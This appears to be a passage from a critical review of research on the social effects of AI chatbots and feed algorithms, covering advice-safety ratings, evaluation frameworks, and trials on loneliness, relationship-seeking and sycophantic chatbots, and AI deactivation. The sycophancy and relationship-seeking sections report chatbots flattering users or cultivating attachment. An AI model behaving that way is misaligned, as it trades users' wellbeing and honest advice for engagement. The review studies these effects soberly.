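The researchers collected about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance and used a language model to distil them into general questions that anyone might ask. They kept 48 of these questions and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice separately invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

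Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, scored the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated answers once for a generic user and once with access to a client's profile.

Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell to about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for all three models on both health and finance. For clients of medium vulnerability, it fell by about a point on health and barely changed on finance. Low-vulnerability clients scored 5 to 6, so the generic rating was, if anything, slightly too low for them. Rating advice without specifying the user in effect assumes an average user, which hid the risk to highly vulnerable clients.

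Kempermann and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would adapt its advice if users mentioned their circumstances, by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. One version started with the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and another with the facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The order made no significant difference, largely because the two groups had picked nearly the same facts. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score the same answers received when rated without a client profile.

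This is good evidence that the rating depends on context, but weaker evidence that the advice was dangerous. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against those of human experts. A rater that has just read a list of debts and illnesses may mark down almost any general advice, including advice that a competent adviser would have given. The consistency across models and subjects doesn't rule this out, because the same rater scored them all. The study adds information about users to what is still a test of outputs. Nobody acted on the advice, and a human-interaction study would have to find out what people did with it.

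### Attempts to put the idea into practice

Several programmes have tried to turn the general idea into a procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built its ARIA programme from model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and field testing.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, also pair red teaming with field testing, using red teaming to discover failures and field testing to find out how common they are in regular use. *Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no measurements. It distinguishes a system's immediate outputs (first-order effects) from the longer-term consequences of using it (second-order effects). Benchmarks measure only first-order effects. For second-order effects, the paper suggests methods such as programme evaluation, which could address whether AI assistants improve the quality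 of work. Before any testing, evaluators would meet with the people affected to agree on what the problem is and what would probably happen without the evaluation.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) sets out a more detailed procedure in six stages, using the example of an imaginary school that is considering adopting a chatbot. Evaluators first interview school leaders and teachers, who worry that staff and pupils will defer to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement. The evaluators name this concern "over-reliance" and decide what behaviour would reveal it. They then run trials with a varied group of participants, including people who don't use AI. One measure in the analysis is how often a teacher checks whether chatbot-written quizzes cover what pupils are supposed to learn. Finally, the evaluators take the findings back to the school and keep monitoring for changes,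 from individual pupils up to the whole district.

The paper doesn't take any school through these stages and reports no results. It acknowledges that the work is slower than running automated tests and needs specialists from several disciplines, ethical safeguards for participants and enough participants to generalise from, which many organisations couldn't manage alone.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a plan by the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, for organisations to share the cost of trials by sponsoring them on common infrastructure instead of each building their own. Thousands of people would work remotely through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. FRAME would record whether they used the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its recommendations and whether they went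 back to their old way of working. It would also run scripted chatbot sessions on the same tasks, and comparing the two would show how far the results of automated tests differ from actual use.

FRAME plans to publish six groups of indicators, ranging from rates of use and time spent correcting errors to early signs of harm and longer-term cultural change. The white paper describes infrastructure still in development and gives no trial results. Even once it is complete, volunteers would be doing set tasks in what the paper calls a sandbox. A dispatcher who overrides an AI system at work might have to explain herself to a manager, but she risks nothing by doing so in a simulation. Repeating these tasks could show how volunteers' habits change, but would be weak evidence about a whole culture.

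These last three proposals come from papers with the same lead author, Reva Schwartz, and the CIRCLE work was done within FRAME, so their agreement is not evidence that separate groups reached the same solution.

### Whether a measure captures the harm

Any such programme has to quantify concerns like over-reliance, bias and loss of autonomy. These are constructs, abstract ideas that evaluators can measure only through proxies. A measure is valid to the extent that it captures the intended construct.

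Measures can fail this test by counting harmless associations as stereotypes. Weidinger and colleagues cite a critique of work that measured stereotyping in language models by the words they associated with each other. Some of the pairs were harmful, but others were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could appear prejudiced for linking Norway with one of its exports.

People can also use a sound measure for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Researchers built the Winogender and Winobias benchmarks to test how programs work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers then adopted them as tests of social bias in general, although they cover only links between gender and occupation. Later evaluators of image generators looked for bias in the same links. Of the 95 evaluations of unfair representation and toxic content that Rauh and colleagues found, 23% measured associations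 between occupation and binary gender. Religion, disability, age and social class got much less attention.

Autonomy is even harder to measure, because people disagree about what it is. The measure of over-reliance in *CIRCLE* is how often a teacher checks the chatbot's quizzes. A teacher may check fewer quizzes because a year of them has turned up no errors, which is reasonable, or because they have stopped thinking about it, and the records will look the same. Evaluators could distinguish the two cases by planting errors in some quizzes and counting how many each teacher catches. But that would measure vigilance, which is only part of what people mean by autonomy.

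Weidinger and colleagues recommend basing each definition on existing research and the views of varied groups, writing down what it leaves out, and comparing several measures of the same construct. If the measures disagree, at least one is capturing something else. Evaluators who start from the concerns of teachers, as CIRCLE does, are more likely to study something that matters, but they may still measure it poorly. Capability tests can also measure their subject poorly, as the written biology tests showed.

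### From three layers to a decision

Even with valid measurements, it would be hard to trace an effect on society to its source. Suppose that public trust in news falls as chatbots spread. Many products are in use at once, and each may combine parts from several companies. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with blended soup, where it is hard to tell which ingredient, or combination of ingredients, causes an odd taste. Each company usually sees only the parts it manages. Publishing a model's internal parameters wouldn't solve this, because the instructions, filters and databases that others have added to it may stay hidden.

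Weidinger and colleagues concede that evaluators may fail to detect harms whose effects are small and whose causes are poorly understood. They suggest pilot projects, staged releases and comparisons between organisations that deploy a system differently. These can isolate a cause but may mislead about scale, because an advantage that the first firms gain from a tool can disappear when all their competitors have it. Neumann and Singh propose auditing the interactions between components as well as the components themselves. This would help a developer who needs to know which part to change, but a government may not need to know if the harm comes from chatbots in general and it can regulate them all.

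Weidinger and colleagues say that combining all three layers gives a comprehensive evaluation, but they provide no rule for combining the results. OpenAI, by contrast, sets in advance what follows when a model reaches one of its capability thresholds. The omission is partly deliberate. Weidinger and colleagues expect acceptable levels to vary by use, since false statements matter more in a news service than in a tool for writing fiction, and they want expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation with the people affected to set those levels. They also warn that merging many tests into one score can hide poor performance for a particular group.

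Those are sound reasons to avoid a universal formula, but they are of little help to a company deciding whether to release a new model that makes fewer factual errors than the old one but whose users have stopped checking its answers. Weidinger and colleagues insist that evaluations should have real consequences, up to suspending a product already in use, yet their framework would allow the company either to release this model or to withhold it.

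## Experiments that follow users over weeks

A company facing that decision would first need to know how its users are changing, which it can learn only by following the same people over time. Researchers do this in two ways. In an assignment experiment, they randomly assign people to different versions of an AI system and have them use it in a set way. In a deactivation experiment, they recruit people who already use AI and pay a randomly chosen group to stop for a while.

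Assigning people to use a chatbot works well for comparing designs. To test whether a warmer chatbot makes people more attached to it, a researcher can change only the warmth. But the researcher also decides how people use the chatbot, often for a few minutes a day on topics from a list, and people who are paid to chat may not behave like people who open an app because they want to. Deactivation studies estimate what changes when people stop a habit they already have, but they can't isolate which feature of the product caused the change.

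Experiments that assign people to start using AI need participants who don't use it yet, and such people are becoming scarce. Nearly half of the participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, so five minutes a day was not much of a change for them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third of a representative sample of UK adults said they had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. People who still avoid AI in a few years will probably be unusual in other ways too, so results from them may not apply to anyone else. For this reason, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that researchers may increasingly need deactivation experiments.

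Stopping isn't quite the same as never having started, though. Someone who has taken every question to a chatbot for two years may have lost touch with the colleague she used to ask, and two weeks without AI may not bring that friendship back. She may also be worse off at first just because her routines no longer work.

### Nine groups for four weeks

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, tested each of their three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a livelier voice) with each of three kinds of conversation. Some participants could talk about anything. Others got a daily prompt that was either personal (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

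These assignments had small effects. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal conversations ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but slightly less dependent. The differences between voice and text are hard to attribute to the voice itself, because the versions also differed in what they said. The text version expressed empathy in 47% of its messages, the lively voice in 43% and the neutral voice in 29%.

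Allowing for time spent is also an important caveat, because the livelier voice led people to talk for longer, so time was partly a result of the assignment. If longer use makes people lonelier, comparing people who spent equal time with the chatbot leaves out one of the ways the voice could do harm. Somebody who types for ten minutes a day, when most people who type stop at about four, may also differ from somebody who talks for ten. Randomisation made the groups similar at the start, but it didn't ensure that heavy users in one group were similar to heavy users in another.

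In the finding that made headlines, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. For each extra standard deviation of daily use, loneliness was 0.03 of a point higher and dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.10 of a point higher. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT*, which also covered an OpenAI analysis of more than 40 million ChatGPT interactions, summarized the finding as "Higher chatbot usage translates to higher loneliness". But participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned an amount of use, so loneliness during the month could have caused the heavy use.

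Participants as a whole also socialised slightly less by the end of the month. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused the drop.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the results. Some left, and the researchers excluded others, including anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, or returned a main survey more than 72 hours late. The results therefore describe people willing to chat every day for a month for $100. Losing this many participants can also make the randomised groups less comparable. If lonely people got bored with the neutral voice and quit, but stayed with the lively one, the remaining groups would differ in loneliness even if neither voice affected it.

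### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, made five versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, that differed in the degree of a single trait. At one extreme the chatbot joked, confided in the user and claimed to have had experiences of its own, and at the other it was cold and formal. The researchers set the trait by steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Steering is harder for users to override than a developer's written instructions, which they can often talk a chatbot out of following.

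Each of the 2,028 participants was assigned one version of the chatbot to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomised the subject (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy) and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Memory had little effect on any of the outcomes measured.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful than the cold ones. Developers commonly collect ratings after a single conversation when they train models. Here, that would have led them to overestimate how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking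 versions a month later.

People felt about 6 points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this sadness increased over the month even as the chatbots' appeal faded. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so it may be a reaction to the end of the study as much as a steady build-up of attachment. People who had talked to these versions also reported more interest in AI companionship in the future.

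These effects were largest when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking. On a scale from 0 (Llama's ordinary manner) to 1 (the most relationship-seeking version), people liked the chatbot most, and grew most attached to it, at 0.5. The researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year, so commercial products may be moving toward the level with the largest effect.

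After four weeks, average emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and wellbeing scores) was the same whether people had talked to the warm versions or the cold ones (estimated difference 0.00 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The trial was large enough to rule out even quite small average effects, which makes this null result much more informative than most. People who discussed their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed policy.

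The 0.06 SD difference could be a harm, or it could be a benefit that the policy group got and the emotional group missed. To find out, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to a chatbot only once. Discussing policy for a month seemed to improve emotional health, and discussing feelings made no difference. But this comparison is much weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the studies.

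Kirk and colleagues also counted the people who came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They found it in 23% of participants and estimated one additional case for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. They identified the pattern from trends in questionnaire answers over a month, not from a diagnosis, and emotional health in these groups was no worse on average.

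### Three weeks of agreement

A chatbot can also please people by agreeing with them. The first experiments on this used single sessions. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict, according to *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng, then ran their own experiment with 1,099 people. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a sycophantic one did not lead people to blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side. The effect may depend on what researchers measure and what they compare the chatbot with.

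A single session also can't show what happens when the user goes home and a friend disagrees with the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, on topics the researchers chose because flattery could do harm. In each, the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, with different hidden instructions.

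Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to the chatbot and to close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and then persisted, so it is not a weekly effect that adds up over a year.

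The researchers had named four main outcomes in advance, and this was the only one on which the sycophantic chatbot's effect differed significantly from the neutral one's. It didn't change how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. On a secondary measure, listed beforehand as exploratory, its users were less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent just as much time with other people.

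All of these results compare one chatbot with another, so they concern flattery, not AI advice in general. Even the group without a chatbot would be an imperfect stand-in for people who don't use AI, because its members only filled in surveys at the start and end of the study and could presumably keep using their own chatbots in between.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried the three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Participants were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that tuned its product on such choices would end up with the version that made people in the three-week trial slightly less happy with their friends and families. We would expect this pattern if a product can harm people while its metrics improve. The evidence is thin because it combines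 two sets of participants and depends on an exploratory measure, but the comparisons were randomised.

### A bot, a stranger or a journal

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, some students texted every day with Sam, an AI "friend" the researchers designed to listen and sympathise. Others texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

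Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who texted Sam felt less negative afterwards than those who wrote in a journal, but they were no less lonely after two weeks. The journal group makes this result useful because it allows for the possibility that new students might feel less lonely anyway as they settle in, or might benefit from any small daily routine.

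Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and students did respond more to a person's feelings than to Sam's. A simpler explanation is that students in the human group may have been starting real friendships. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the paired students met briefly in person before they began, and that a third of those in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. Comparing a chatbot with a potential friend is fair for a student deciding how to spend her evening, but it doesn't isolate what was missing from Sam's messages.

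The students weren't very lonely to begin with, so Sam could not have reduced their loneliness much. The researchers caution that the trial doesn't show that chatbots cause harm, and that an AI companion might be more helpful to people with few chances to meet others, such as isolated older adults.

### Two weeks without AI

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who used it every day. Their 625 participants lived in the United States and had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for a month or more. Productivity, such as work and errands, was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected, so any effect AI had on these people's social lives did not come mainly from its use as a companion.

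The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which would include any from a phone.

The comparison group also had to give up AI for a single day, both to limit demand effects, which occur when people give the answers they think the researchers want, and to discourage people in that group from leaving the study. If only one group had to give up AI, the study would have prompted only that group to think about life without it.

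Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). They recorded more social interactions in short daily surveys, and the difference grew over time. They worked about as many hours as the one-day group. Their mood and general psychological wellbeing did not change detectably.

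The claim in the paper's abstract that deactivation significantly increased time spent socialising needs qualifying. In the daily surveys, the overall difference was 0.13 SD, which was not significant at the usual level (P = 0.077). Only the widening of the gap over the two weeks was significant.

Zhao and colleagues think AI displaces small exchanges with other people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may call a relative, and the call has value beyond the recipe. In written comments, 7.7% of the 14-day group mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, although 42.3% noticed little or no change in their social lives. An exploratory analysis also linked more time and satisfaction with others in the first week to less loneliness in the second.

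Other evidence for this explanation is weak. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* mentions a preprint in which 248 office workers read imaginary scenarios and were less inclined to ask a colleague for help when the scenario involved AI, but people don't always do what they say they would. One of Zhao and colleagues' results also fits the explanation poorly. If AI crowds out other people, those who used it for longer each day should have gained more by stopping, but the number of hours made no difference. People who had held their accounts for longer did gain more. Perhaps they had built more of their lives around AI, or early adopters differ in some other way.

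Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had stopped using AI for 14 days were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 SD. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, differences that had not appeared at the end of the 14 days. Benefits that appear only after people have gone back to using AI are hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that some effects take longer to develop.

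### How far to trust the deactivation result

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, three times the effect they found. When a study is too small to reliably detect an effect, significant results tend to be overestimates, because an accurate estimate would usually not reach significance. Surveying each person up to five times made this study more precise than a single before-and-after comparison would have been. Even so, the P-value of 0.028 corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

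The one-day group also had a higher dropout rate, with 74.3% completing the final survey compared with 85.9% of the 14-day group. Money probably explains much of this difference, since people who stayed off AI for 14 days received an $80 bonus and people who managed one day received $5.71. The researchers' method for handling missing answers assumes that people who left would have answered much like similar people who stayed. If those who left the one-day group were instead the people whose social lives were improving, those who remained would be lonelier than the group as a whole, and the 14-day group would look better by comparison.

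Dropout is unlikely to have created the whole effect, but it could easily have made the result statistically significant. If the one-day group had kept as many people as the other, the extra people would have made up about 13.5% of those answering. To produce the whole difference of 0.10 SD, their loneliness would have had to fall by roughly 0.7 SD (0.10 divided by 0.135) more than that of the people who stayed, which is hard to believe over two weeks. But the interval only just excludes zero, so a difference of less than 0.1 SD between leavers and stayers would be enough to make the result non-significant.

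Imperfect compliance may instead have made the estimate somewhat smaller than the effect of giving up AI. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished, 81.4% avoided AI completely, and the analysis counted the rest as though they had too. Some people may also have used AI undetected, because the extension blocked sites only in Chrome and the account check covered only ChatGPT. The researchers would have learned that someone used Gemini on her phone only if she told them.

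Demand effects are harder to rule out, because participants knew they were being paid to give up AI, and many could have guessed that the study was looking for benefits. They also reported their own loneliness and social contact. If they had been trying to please the researchers, they would presumably have reported better moods as well, and they didn't. But two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group said they were spending considerably less time using AI than the other group (0.43 SD less), while ChatGPT usage records, which 326 people agreed to share, showed no significant difference. The records may be too variable to show a real reduction, or people may have cut down on other assistants. Some may also have exaggerated how much their AI use had changed, in which case they could have exaggerated changes in their loneliness too.

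The participants were people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who needed it for a job, or couldn't imagine two weeks without it, would have turned the offer down. Stopping might have the largest effects, good or bad, on those users.

The researchers also changed their main analysis. They had registered a plan to compare the groups at the final survey, adjusting for initial answers, but instead used all the surveys and accounted for participants' demographics. They disclosed the change and reported that a version of the original analysis, weighted for dropout, gave effects of similar size and direction. This is reassuring about the size of the effect, but less so about whether it would have been statistically significant under the original plan.

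The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared on 18 November 2026, and Dolan (2026) still described it as a preprint on 4 December in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*. A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants, but the company had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and the result is unfavourable to its product.

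### Comparing the trials

The five trials measured loneliness, social life and mood in different ways, but their results line up better than their headlines.

| Trial | Comparison | Loneliness and social life | Mood and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, for equal time spent | Voice users 0.03 to 0.04 of a point less lonely (scale of 1 to 4) | Not a main outcome |
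| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or cold chatbot | No detectable difference | Better mood just after chats, no difference in emotional health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Sycophantic group less satisfied with social interactions (0.20 SD) | Better mood just after chats, no difference in longer-run wellbeing |
| UBC | AI friend or journal | No difference in loneliness | Less negative mood just after chats |
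| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | 14-day group less lonely (0.10 SD), with more contact in person | No detectable difference |

In three of the trials, chatbots designed to be warm, supportive or agreeable improved people's mood just after a conversation, but none of the three showed that this led to better emotional health or less loneliness. No trial showed a large average harm, and any effects on social life were no more than about 0.2 standard deviations.

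The deactivation result may be compatible with the trials in which chatbots made nobody lonelier. Kirk and colleagues compared people who were all talking to a chatbot, so they could not detect an effect that every chatbot has. In the student trial, Sam was added to each student's day without replacing anything in particular. Only the deactivation experiment removed the whole habit, including the spreadsheets and shopping questions. If the loss comes from not asking other people for things, it would show up only in that experiment.

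The trials differ on how AI might affect social life. Users of the sycophantic chatbot saw as much of other people as before but enjoyed it less. People who gave up AI saw more of others, and their satisfaction with those interactions rose, though the increase just missed statistical significance. Both findings could be true, since one trial tested flattering advice on personal problems and the other tested everyday use, but neither trial replicates the other.

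In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier. If the time spent had caused the loneliness, heavy users should have benefited most from stopping, but in the deactivation experiment they didn't. This makes it more likely that the earlier correlation reflects who becomes a heavy user, though it doesn't settle the question, because the two studies had different participants and kinds of use.

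### Years, children and crises

None of these trials gave people AI, or kept them off it, for longer than four weeks. In that time the appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot fell by more than half, so first-week results would have been a poor guide to the fourth week. There is little reason to think that fourth-week results would predict effects in the second year any better. People might get used to a flattering chatbot and discount what it tells them, or they might slowly stop calling their friends. Deactivation had a stronger effect on people with older accounts, which hints that effects build up over time, but early ChatGPT users chose to join and may differ from later users in other ways. Researchers running an experiment for years would have to pay people to stay off tools that their jobs may come to require, and participants would keep dropping out.

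Every participant was an adult. Young people also use these systems heavily. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a survey in which 12% of US teenagers turned to chatbots for personal support, and Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% have used AI companions. An ethics board might well object to assigning a thirteen-year-old to a chatbot built to seek a relationship. Taking a chatbot away for two weeks would be easier to justify, but the results from adults might not apply to children. The adults in the deactivation experiment could go back to asking friends and relatives for help, as they had before ChatGPT, whereas a child who has always asked a chatbot has no such habit to return to.

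These trials are also too small to measure rare crises. If 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI's platform data indicate, a group of 625 people would include about 0.4 cases on average in a given week. Trials also tend to be safer than ordinary use. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use and gave participants details of mental health support with each survey, and Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout. Even when a crisis occurs, it may barely change the average. If a chatbot lowered the emotional health of one person in a thousand by 3 SD and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by 0.003 SD, well within the margin of error of even the largest of these trials.

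## Field experiments on live platforms

A platform field experiment is any randomised change to a live product with outcomes measured among its real users, whoever runs it. Developers call their own routine experiments A/B tests. The operator of a large product can experiment on a million people without recruiting any of them. Its software converts each account's ID into an effectively random number, shows a new version of the product to accounts whose number falls below a cut-off, and keeps the rest on the old version.

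People in a field experiment on a live platform use the product for their own reasons, rather than chatting for five minutes a day on a set topic. They often don't know which change is being tested, so they can't easily give the answers they think researchers want. Random assignment prevents confounding, and large samples keep chance differences small. With two equal groups and N people in total, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as about 5.6/√N standard deviations (SD), which is 0.18 SD for 1,000 people and 0.006 SD for a million.

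A field experiment gives strong evidence about one change, compared with the version other users had at the time. It covers only the outcomes that are measured, and most users ignore surveys about how lonely they are or what they think of their political opponents.

Social media feeds have the longest public record of field experiments. A feed algorithm is an AI system that chooses and orders posts for each user, usually by predicting what that user will engage with. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Feeds are an older example of AI systems that developers tune on users' reactions, so researchers have had longer to study the consequences.

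### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics design experiments on its Facebook and Instagram users. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the lead academics had the final say over what they published.

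In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), researchers moved a random sample of consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, with the newest posts first. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Yet their attitudes did not change significantly over the three-month study. They were no more or less hostile to the other party (affective polarisation), and they knew about as much about politics as people who kept the algorithm.

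However, Meta was changing the algorithm while the experiment ran. Around the election, it made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues estimated the effect from separate Meta data on more than a thousand news outlets in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). The share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that began on 3 November 2020, 40 days into the 91-day experiment.

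Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Some of this protection came from temporary emergency measures, so a reader could overestimate how well Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues did caution that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they did not report the emergency measures.

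Without the measures, the algorithmic feed would probably still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the measures cut that share by 24% throughout the experiment, removing them would raise it from 59% to about 78% of the chronological feed's share (0.591 divided by 0.76). This estimate is rough, because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently and the measures overlapped with only part of the experiment. The polarisation finding is harder to adjust for the measures. For more than half of its duration, the study compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that filtered untrustworthy content more strictly than usual, so the null result is weaker evidence about the ordinary algorithm.

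Bagchi and colleagues point out that the academics had registered their plans in advance, but that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed during the study. The researchers raise this as a possibility and give no evidence that Meta did so.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a related experiment, in which researchers removed political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of randomly chosen users, out of 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to the candidates' own supporters, who needed little persuading.

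### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Taking away the whole product detectably changed how people felt. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had spent at least 15 minutes a day on the respective platform. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, after circulating as a working paper.

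The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The later trial that paid people to give up AI assistants used the same arrangement. Meta closed the accounts itself and could see who came back. On an average day in the last five weeks, 15–20% of the six-week groups used the platform, compared with about 90% of the others.

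After the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Facebook result remained significant after the researchers corrected for all 61 outcomes in the wider project, but the Instagram result did not. On average, these effects are equivalent to 3.8% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is about 22% of the average benefit of a psychological intervention such as mindfulness training, estimated at 0.27 SD in one review, and the Instagram effect is about 15%.

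Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the score by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for young men and for older people of both sexes were less than half that. This fits public worries about Instagram and young women. However, the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the four groups were not quite statistically significant (P = 0.062).

Among participants who agreed to share their phone-use data, leaving Facebook cut use of its app by 37 minutes a day but total app time by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram cut use of its app by 20 minutes a day and did not detectably reduce total app time. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps, and offers little evidence about what would happen if people spent the time with friends instead.

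The large sample did not make the participants typical of Facebook users. Meta invited 10.6 million users, and fewer than 1% of them completed the study. Allcott and colleagues gave some people's answers more weight so that the sample resembled ordinary users in features such as race, education and party, but this can't correct for differences the study didn't record, such as already wanting to quit.

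The researchers also analysed their data using standard correlational methods, as they would have without an experiment. The results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, so a reader couldn't correct for the bias by assuming that correlations always exaggerate the harm.

### Experiments without the company's help

Researchers outside a company can't assign people to experimental groups within its software, but they can pay people to change a setting or install a browser extension, a small program that can read and alter web pages.

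Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to study Twitter's algorithm in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in a mixed order. Nobody's feed changed, so the study measured what the algorithm selected and how people immediately reacted, not the algorithm's lasting effects.

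The algorithm selected posts that were angrier (by 0.47 SD) and more hostile to the author's political opponents (0.24 SD). After reading its selections, people felt worse about their own political opponents (0.17 SD). Readers also felt more of all four emotions measured, including happiness, but anger increased most. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the algorithms that bring people back.

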